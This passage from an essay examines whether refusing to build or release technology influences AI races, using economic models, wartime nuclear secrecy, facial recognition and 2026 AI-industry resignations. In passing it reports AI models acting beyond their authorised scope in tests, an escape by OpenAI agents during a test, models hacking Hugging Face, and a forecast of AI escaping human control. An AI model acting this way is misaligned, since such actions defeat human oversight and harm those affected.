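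In the score contest, with r = 0.1, this quantity never exceeds 0.4. Two firms that are level always gain 0.8, so their race has no limit. By the same calculation, a firm whose rival never entered would still stop, at about level 3. Staying out would let the technology go further than it did in the first version, but it would also limit the race.

### A third firm, and firms that grow bolder

A frontier developer has several competitors, so when it leaves, the others still compete with each other. Fudenberg and Koh say their argument for a ceiling extends to any number of firms, since each firm that stops can count on the rest seeing it and stopping in turn. But the ceiling rises as the number of firms grows. If three firms split the score contest's prize equally, each can still win the other two thirds, and the ceiling becomes 3.94. With four firms it is 4.15.

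One firm leaving a field of four therefore lowers the ceiling by only about 0.2, if it leaves no business for the others to compete for. The same exit from a field of two lowers it from 3.47 to 1.01. This weakens the hope that a single AI company could calm the whole industry by leaving, but each exit has more effect than the one before.

Fudenberg and Koh do not model newcomers. If an equally capable firm enters as soon as another leaves, the race returns to its old ceiling and the abstainer has achieved at most a delay. A newcomer that starts far behind is less of a threat to the leader, at least until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also hold every firm's speed constant, so they leave out the researchers and chips that a departing company would free up for its competitors. These could make the remaining firms faster even though those firms would have less reason to hurry.

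Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that the effect of an exit could also reverse if the risk depended on every firm's technology, not only the leader's. Two laboratories near the frontier might be more dangerous than one, since either could have the accident. If one stopped, the other would face less danger and might therefore decide to go further.

If the rival quits at level 2 and the disaster rate immediately halves, a rough calculation for the score contest has the remaining firm stopping at about level 3.75, further than the original race would have gone. The total chance of disaster still falls from 78% to 69%, because the advance beyond level 2 is safer. A firm that goes further after its rival quits therefore does not always make disaster more likely, though a smaller fall in the disaster rate or a later exit would change these figures.

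### Going slower

At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei mainly discussed pace, which firms in this model can't change. The firms also know the disaster rate from the start, so they learn nothing by waiting.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider how a firm learns about a technology. It learns by advancing the technology and seeing what happens, and also by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Advancing too quickly is risky if the technology can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits.

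In one model, a regulator does not know how a firm learns about its technology or how much it stands to gain, and the firm gives less weight to harm relative to benefits than society does. The regulator provably gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period that changes as evidence comes in. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. The cap also gives researchers time to develop safety measures.

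This gives abstainers another possible source of influence. If a company's exit makes its rivals advance more slowly towards the same final level, the exit would have no benefit under the analysis in *Racing to Ruin*, but people might use the extra time to discover a danger or find a way to prevent it. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a single firm under a regulator, though, so their work doesn't show whether an exit would slow rivals. By September 2026, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

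### Why other models favour holding back

People who want their country to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view in order to reject it. In the dilemma, two countries each score 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

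Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute these scores. They argue that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control over AI and a preventive war by a country afraid of losing the race. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If a country does worse by racing alone than it would if both sides held back, racing is no longer its best response to a rival that holds back. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because a country can influence its opponent through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

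In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a state to prefer pausing to racing. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states equally. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

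If the two states are evenly matched and fairly sure what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas imply that both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 2.2 in one of the paper's cases, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

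The result is less encouraging when one state is ahead. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader pauses even though its chance of winning falls to 67%, and the laggard races because its own chance rises from 10% to 33%. As opponents of abstention fear, the leader's restraint makes racing more attractive to the state behind it.

The argument for racing differs from these models mainly in its assumption about how bad losing is compared with catastrophe. If losing the race is the worst outcome, a state should race even against a rival that holds back. If a shared catastrophe is much worse than losing, the state should stop when its rival does, and perhaps even when its rival doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh get both results from one model because the disaster rate in it grows. Early on, a firm advances whatever its rival does, but later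 it wants to stop if its rival will too.

The models also differ in whether one side can respond to the other's decision. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose once, so a pause can't change the rival's decision. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival exit and respond to it. Without that response, abstaining has no influence over a rival. But watching a competitor doesn't always help. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams that know more about each other's progress cut more corners on safety. A company has reason to relax when it learns that a rival has stopped, but reason to hurry when it learns that the rival is catching up.

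It is easier to argue for a moratorium than for abstaining alone. A state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model still has a chance of building superintelligence first and safely, which a company gives up if it refuses to build it at all.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but none required a government to give up a lead in AI. Amodei took the danger seriously at Davos but still didn't think his company could slow down while foreign rivals kept going. He was much more hopeful about reaching an understanding with Hassabis, whom he could talk to and apparently trusted, although antitrust law may limit what two competitors can agree to.

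## Withholding research results and finished systems

The firms in the economists' models of an AI race can only advance or stop. Real developers can also make something dangerous and keep it to themselves, without needing an agreement with their rivals. This gives them influence until someone else can make the same thing.

### Szilard's campaign to keep fission secret

The physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear explosives in the 1930s, before anyone knew how to make one. He had realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, each could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists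 with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had discovered the fission of uranium. If uranium released neutrons when it split, a chain reaction might be possible, and he wanted to keep that possibility secret from Germany. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, took the proposal for secrecy to his colleague Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not a remote possibility "if it means that we may die of it".

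Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the most likely to do the same experiments. He said he might cable later to propose keeping results secret. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

By the middle of March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. When they heard that Joliot's group had reported its result in *Nature*, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He expected Joliot to agree to secrecy eventually if the Americans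 kept withholding their results, since they could read his results but he couldn't read theirs.

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted the plan would work. An American group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was part of the plan, so only the French still had to agree.

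Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If others published first, the group might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power. The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers out of Germany. And an American news release had wrongly implied that the group in Washington had announced the same discovery first, which made it seem that the discovery was already public.

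On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission; the true figure is about 2.5. That month three German scientists alerted their government to the possibilities of fission in two separate letters, and a British physicist warned his own government. The Columbia group had meanwhile given up withholding its papers and told the *Physical Review* to print them.

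One group's refusal was therefore enough to defeat a plan that nearly everyone else had accepted. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. If any member of a group can release something alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most willing to release it, even when all of them mean well. If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

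### How physicists censored themselves in 1940

After the war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act, and suggested paying young physicists extra because not publishing would damage their careers. The only response came in April 1940, when an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

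Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged this in June. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications. He wrote to journal editors and asked to see any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and sent the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note praising the authors' public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, though the government had taken no part and nobody had to obey.

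Breit's plan protected authors' credit much as Szilard's had, but he needed the cooperation of only one country, and he could write to editors as an officer of its leading scientific body. The war also helped him. As German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Weart concludes that late secrecy can be far better than none.

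Szilard and Breit withheld results from Germany so that their own side could build the technology first. Someone who refused to build it and wanted to keep a result from everyone would face the same difficulties, and would also have to persuade people at home who wanted to use the result.

### Whether the graphite secret misled Germany

The secrecy may have mattered most for a measurement that Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson made in the spring of 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Heavy water works well but is scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, is much easier to get, and Fermi and Anderson found that it absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, then persuaded him to keep it secret.

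In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water from Norway. *Piles of piles* (2020) notes that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. He adds that British and Soviet scientists also neglected carbon, so the secrecy may have slowed an ally's work as well as Germany's.

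Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a different explanation of the German decision. They use millibarns to express how readily a material absorbs neutrons. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best graphite that German industry could supply in quantity. He burned some of it, found that the ash accounted for 1.7, and attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could work only if the graphite measured below 7.8, so even pure carbon would have left almost no margin.

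Bothe had made two mistakes that American scientists also made or nearly made. He calculated absorption using the same wrong value that Fermi used for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. He also assumed that any boron, a powerful absorber of neutrons, would stay in the ash when a sample was burned, but much of it escapes. The table gives Park and colleagues' corrected figures. Its last column shows how much boron would absorb as many neutrons as all of a sample's impurities together.

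| Graphite | Absorption (millibarns) | Boron equivalent (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, United States | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, United States | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first American reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany was also desperately short of coke, which it needed to make steel as well as graphite. The Americans had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and could commandeer a manufacturer to process it.

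Keeping Fermi and Anderson's figure for carbon secret probably mattered much less than Weart supposed. If the two had published it, the Germans would have seen a value of 3.0 and might have started looking for impurities a few months earlier. But Heisenberg had already predicted the same figure in 1939, and knowing it would not have given Germany better coke. The figure was also not very reliable. Park and colleagues think Fermi came so close to the modern value by accident, and a repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

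Others can soon reach a result that a scientist withholds. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that might itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June the *Physical Review* published a paper on the first step of the process by Berkeley researchers who had not seen its connection with fission. In July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported to the German authorities that a reactor might breed a new explosive element. He had the wrong element in mind, but he had reached the main idea less than two months after Turner.

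### Side effects of the secrecy

When scientists suddenly stop publishing, outsiders can guess why. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short piece marking his birth, says he inferred that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research. Flerov had reason to look, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had announced in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books calls the paper important and says it met with public silence.

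The letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg say in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its nuclear scientists. Flerov's inference was still correct, and anyone who read the journals could have made it. Breit's committee could have made the gap less obvious by letting through more papers that seemed harmless, but each one might have helped the Germans.

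Szilard also used a withheld result to press the government for money. In October 1939 a government committee promised about $6,000 for graphite, but by February nothing had arrived. Szilard wrote a paper showing how a reactor of uranium and graphite could work and sent it to the *Physical Review*, asking the editor to delay printing it. He then arranged for Albert Einstein to warn the White House that the paper would appear unless someone held it up. Lanouette, in *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, calls this "political blackmail" and says that the money soon came. Since the government had already promised the money, the threat at most hurried the payment. The money bought the graphite for the measurement that Fermi then agreed to keep secret.

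This is leverage in the strict sense, since Szilard had something the government wanted kept quiet and could choose whether to publish it. His leverage depended on officials believing that he might, though hardly anyone wanted secrecy more than he did. He later lost control of the secrecy he had started. The army took over in 1942, and after the war it classified a petition he had organised about the use of the bomb.

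### Wiener's missile paper

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to keep his work from the US military. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper he had written during the war on controlled missiles, Wiener refused in a letter that *The Atlantic* published in January 1947. The New York Review of Books quotes his promise not to publish future work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He also cancelled a talk on computing because the military was paying for the conference, according to Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*.

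Wiener could not keep the paper from the company. He told the researcher that it belonged to a government organisation, which was free to supply it (Wiener, 1947). Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column for an American socialist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and said that Wiener recognised this. The refusal got national attention but could achieve little more, because the government organisation held the paper.

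Norbert Wiener controlled the future work he had promised to withhold, but he soon doubted that withholding it would help. In *Cybernetics* (1948), where he published his ideas about control and communication, he wrote that scientists could not suppress these developments. He thought that trying to do so would only leave the field to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He preferred to make sure that the public understood where the work was leading.

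### Facial recognition

Companies can also withhold finished systems. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that Google had built technology to identify people from photographs of their faces and had decided not to release it. He was worried that people would use it in very bad ways. As far as he knew, it was the only technology that Google had built and then stopped for such a reason.

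Google's restraint may have kept face search from the public for about five years. In 2016 a Russian company released FindFace, an app that matched photographs of strangers to profiles on the social network VKontakte. In January 2020 *The New York Times* revealed that a little-known American start-up, Clearview AI, had copied more than 3 billion images from Facebook, YouTube and other websites and was selling a face search engine to the police. Clearview said that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year.

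Clearview did not need Google's software, because researchers had openly published much better methods in the meantime. It also had less reputation to protect. A large company with billions of users has a lot to lose from a privacy scandal, while an unknown start-up may gain customers from one. The companies best placed to build a face search engine were therefore the least likely to sell one, and their restraint left the market to a company that cared less about the objections.

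Three large companies withdrew from parts of the facial recognition market in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until there was a national law. Clearview announced that it would carry on, as did the specialist companies that already supplied many police forces, such as NEC and Idemia.

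Congress did not pass a law during Amazon's one-year ban, and in 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely. The withdrawals removed well-known suppliers and made the product less respectable, much as Glover thought a scientist's refusal could make weapons work less respectable. But they didn't stop the police from buying it. In 2023 IBM itself won a contract of about $70 million to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching. IBM maintained that this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

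A state law restricted Clearview more than its competitors' restraint did. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law. In 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling most private companies in the United States access to its database, but it could still sell to most police forces.

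### Language models from GPT-2 to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made withholding a public issue in AI in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, which it withheld because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time and watched for misuse.

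Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, explains why there are many such intermediate choices. Developers can share only an idea, or add a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model or a finished product. The less they share, the more skill and money other people need to reproduce the work. Hagendorff doubted that withholding work would help for long, because free websites were already offering what OpenAI and others had held back. One of his examples, Talk to Transformer, ran on versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already released, so it doesn't show that anyone was catching up. His example of Grover does show this, because the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built it themselves to write and detect fake news.

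In August 2019 two young researchers from Brown University released their own replication of the full GPT-2, and estimated that anyone else could train one for about $50,000. OpenAI released the original in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time. The harm that OpenAI feared had not happened, so we can't tell whether withholding the model prevented any. The episode got AI researchers arguing about what they should publish. It also set a precedent for OpenAI's later business. In 2020 the company sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the parameters, which let it monitor users and charge them.

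A company can lose staff by withholding a system, as Google did with its chatbot LaMDA. Google demonstrated LaMDA in 2021 but did not open it to the public, partly because it might say false or offensive things. Two of the engineers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had wanted Google to release it, and they left that year to found their own chatbot company. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a public chatbot of its own about ten weeks later. A withheld system can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA model did in 2023. Meta offered the model's parameters only to approved researchers that February, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

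Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because criminals could have used the model's skill at finding software flaws to break into systems that nobody had yet repaired. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could find and fix the flaws first.

The US government reacted quickly, even though Anthropic was in a dispute with the Defense Department. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. Axios places the Mythos announcement first in a series of disclosures that built pressure over the following months for the government to intervene. Withholding the model probably made the warning more convincing, since Anthropic was giving up sales. But every rival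 also learned from the announcement that a model could do this, and merely knowing that something is possible can encourage other people to try it. Hagendorff discusses this danger using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "idea hazard".

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was narrower. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI kept the base model, from which it could train further versions, and released a near equivalent, so it withheld one version with a dangerous fault but gave up little of the underlying capability. This may well have protected users, but it would hardly slow the development of AI, and rivals had no reason to rush to reproduce the faulty version.

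### How long a withheld system stays scarce

A developer that withholds a system delays its spread only until someone else builds an equivalent and releases it. The delay depends on the fastest rival willing to release one, so it can be short even if most rivals are slow or careful.

Suppose a rival takes 12 months on average to match a withheld system, with the same chance of succeeding in any month. If four such rivals work independently, the first will succeed after an average of 12 ÷ 4 = 3 months. The wait rises only to 4 months if one of the four also agrees to withhold, and to 12 if three do. In reality, rivals rely on the same published research and similar chips, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the first would probably take longer than 3 months.

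Open-weight models are the most important rivals here because nobody can recall them. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated the gap at four to eight months. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates predate Mythos, and by the summer of 2026 Axios was describing the gap as closing.

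Such estimates probably understate how long competitors would take to match a withheld model. They count from a model's release, but a company may finish the model months earlier. Competitors also train their own models on the answers of released ones, which they couldn't do with a withheld model. But the estimates mostly rely on general tests of ability, and a smaller model with special training might match a withheld one much sooner at a single dangerous task, such as finding software flaws.

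Withholding a system for even a few months can have a lasting effect if people use the time well. If a company uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in its software, the repair still protects its customers after a rival releases a similar model. People had less opportunity to protect themselves from facial recognition. Between 2011 and 2020 they went on posting billions of photographs of their faces, and most American states had no law like the one in Illinois. When Clearview arrived, its search engine was probably more useful than Google's would have been nine years earlier.

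Developers can only withhold results or systems they already have. Szilard could delay a paper on reactors because he had done the calculations, and Anthropic could choose who used Mythos because it had trained the model. A researcher who has left a company may still know an unpublished method, but keeping quiet withholds it only from competitors, since the company knows it too. A company that never builds a model has none to withhold or to share with people who repair software. To get one, it has to join the race and accept the risks of having such a model, including theft and the kind of escape that OpenAI's agents managed during a test. People who think building the system is itself too dangerous therefore can't influence the technology this way.

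## Warning the public and advising governments after refusing

People who have no system of their own to withhold can still warn others about what companies or governments are building. Outsiders can rarely check such a warning, so they judge it partly by who gives it and what that person gave up to do so.

### Why a refusal can make a warning believable

A costly signal is an act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would find the sacrifice too great. Suppose half of a company's employees are seriously worried about its technology. Signing an open letter requires little sacrifice, so all the worried employees sign, and so do half of the others, who want to look responsible. A signature then raises the chance that an employee is worried from 50% to 67%. Suppose also that one in ten worried employees would resign and give up valuable shares, but only one in 200 of the others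 would. The chance that an employee who resigns this way is worried is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.005), or about 95%.

In this example, nine out of ten worried employees stay, so a lack of resignations would be poor evidence that a workforce is calm. A resignation also shows only that the person is sincere, and people sometimes make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Resigning can remove a conflict of interest too. When employees of an AI company say that its technology might end the world, cynics suspect them of advertising how powerful it is. When they say it is safe, they may be protecting the value of their shares. Geoffrey Hinton, who later briefed Congress, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. But people who resign can gain new interests, such as a book to sell or a charity that needs donations.

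Technologists who refuse also know things that outsiders don't, including what their colleagues say in private. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, disclosed very little about its models. His main claim was that senior people at AI companies sound more sensible in the press than they do in private, where they admit to being afraid. Outsiders already had some evidence of such fears. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. But an anonymous survey can't show what the people running a particular company believe.

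### Confidentiality, ageing knowledge and repetition

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

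In May, *Vox* reported on these agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by them, and within days the company promised not to take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements. Kokotajlo kept his money, but he did not know he would when he refused to sign. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks.

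OpenAI changed a specific rule soon after the public learned of it, which is unusually clear evidence of influence. Kokotajlo deserves only part of the credit, since *Vox* had also obtained internal documents and two leaders of OpenAI's safety work had resigned that same week. After the change, former employees could criticise the company, but they still had to keep its trade secrets, which may include the best evidence for a warning.

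Their knowledge of a company also goes out of date. When Coxon said that many OpenAI staff had not grasped the stakes, he had already left for Anthropic. He could describe Anthropic up to the day he resigned, but not the models it would train afterwards. Some researchers get new access by joining an outside testing organisation, as Josh Engels did when he moved to METR. Kokotajlo turned to forecasting, which depends less on secrets. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control. Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it, though that doesn't show it changed any policy.

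Repeated warnings can also lose their force, particularly if they give dates that pass uneventfully. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that AI would begin improving itself out of control within months. After Coxon's resignation, a Fortune reporter complained that "another doomsday AI post" had left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

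But a later warning can still draw a larger audience than earlier ones. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares posts by three people who resigned. The post by Jan Leike, one of two safety leaders who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days.

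Sharma's warning was much vaguer than Coxon's. He wrote that "the world is in peril", and Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) quotes him saying that his team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. But he attributed the peril to a series of connected crises as well as to AI and bioweapons. As Gizmodo pointed out, he did not name these crises. His footnote referred readers to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". He gave governments nothing specific to act on, and little that a colleague could confirm or deny.

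### Coxon's resignation and the replies to it

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, *The Wall Street Journal* first reported his comments, so he had probably spoken to the newspaper in advance. Reporters need time to check a story and have more reason to write one their competitors don't have, so a researcher who only posts a resignation should expect a smaller audience.

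In his thread, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. He said Anthropic understood the danger but felt it had to win the race because others would be less careful, a strategy he called a "hubristic gamble". The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* also quotes his proposals. He thought the summer's hacking incidents had made agreements between American companies more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked researchers at the companies to consider what they would be willing to do in the years ahead.

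Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the danger. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers could only nudge AI towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

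Their confirmation mattered because they knew the company as well as Coxon did and still worked there, so nobody could dismiss them as disgruntled former employees. They also had a reason to keep quiet, since Anthropic was preparing to go public. Coxon and his colleagues made each other more believable, which was possible only because some of them had stayed.

Employees at other AI companies soon joined in. The Irish Times, reprinting a *New York Times* article, reports that Julie Steele of OpenAI said AI companies needed to slow down, and that Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday Amodei published a long essay calling for slower development, and Altman,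 Elon Musk and Hassabis quickly supported him.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Democratic Congressman Ro Khanna wanted Congress to create an agency to regulate AI. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

### What was already under way

Much of this had begun before Coxon resigned. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, employees of several AI companies met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that development was too fast. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which later had more than 1,300 signatories.

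*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter asking the US government to make sure that a slowdown would be possible later, in case AI advanced faster than its developers could manage. The letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Their support gave the letter authority but also made it a weaker signal, because employees risked little by signing something their employers had approved.

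OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some of their training before Coxon posted. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to the letter and says the companies were investigating unauthorised actions by their models. The pauses did not end the race, and on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

Executives had also expressed alarm already. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Altman and other leaders of OpenAI had warned only days earlier that AI was entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase. At Davos in January, Amodei had said he wished progress were slower. He might have published his essay even if Coxon had not resigned, but the resignation gave him a strong reason to publish it that week.

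The public was also readier to listen. Lichtenberg cites polls showing that opinion turned against data centres, which house AI companies' computers, in February and March 2026. By September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby, and many worried about electricity prices. A politician who wanted to restrain AI companies for those reasons could now also cite the risk of human extinction.

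Lichtenberg also discusses availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it, even without new evidence. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described the process, thought it could happen with true claims as well as false ones. A cascade could help explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Leike, whose complaint about OpenAI was similar. We therefore can't judge whether Coxon was right by the number of views.

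Coxon very probably caused the replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton, since they were answering him. He probably also caused much of the press coverage and influenced when politicians spoke, though Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. The evidence that he changed what executives were prepared to do is weaker, and there is no evidence that he caused the pauses in August. By mid-September his resignation had mostly changed what people said, and he still needed others to turn that into a rule or an agreement.

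### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn to advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has never had the inside knowledge of a frontier company. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to build superintelligent AI. He soon decided that such an AI would be catastrophic unless people first learned to control it, and the institute spent most of the next two decades on the mathematics of controlling it.

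In 2020 MIRI said its main line of research had largely failed. By January 2024 it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and announced that it would put policy and public communication first. Its aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

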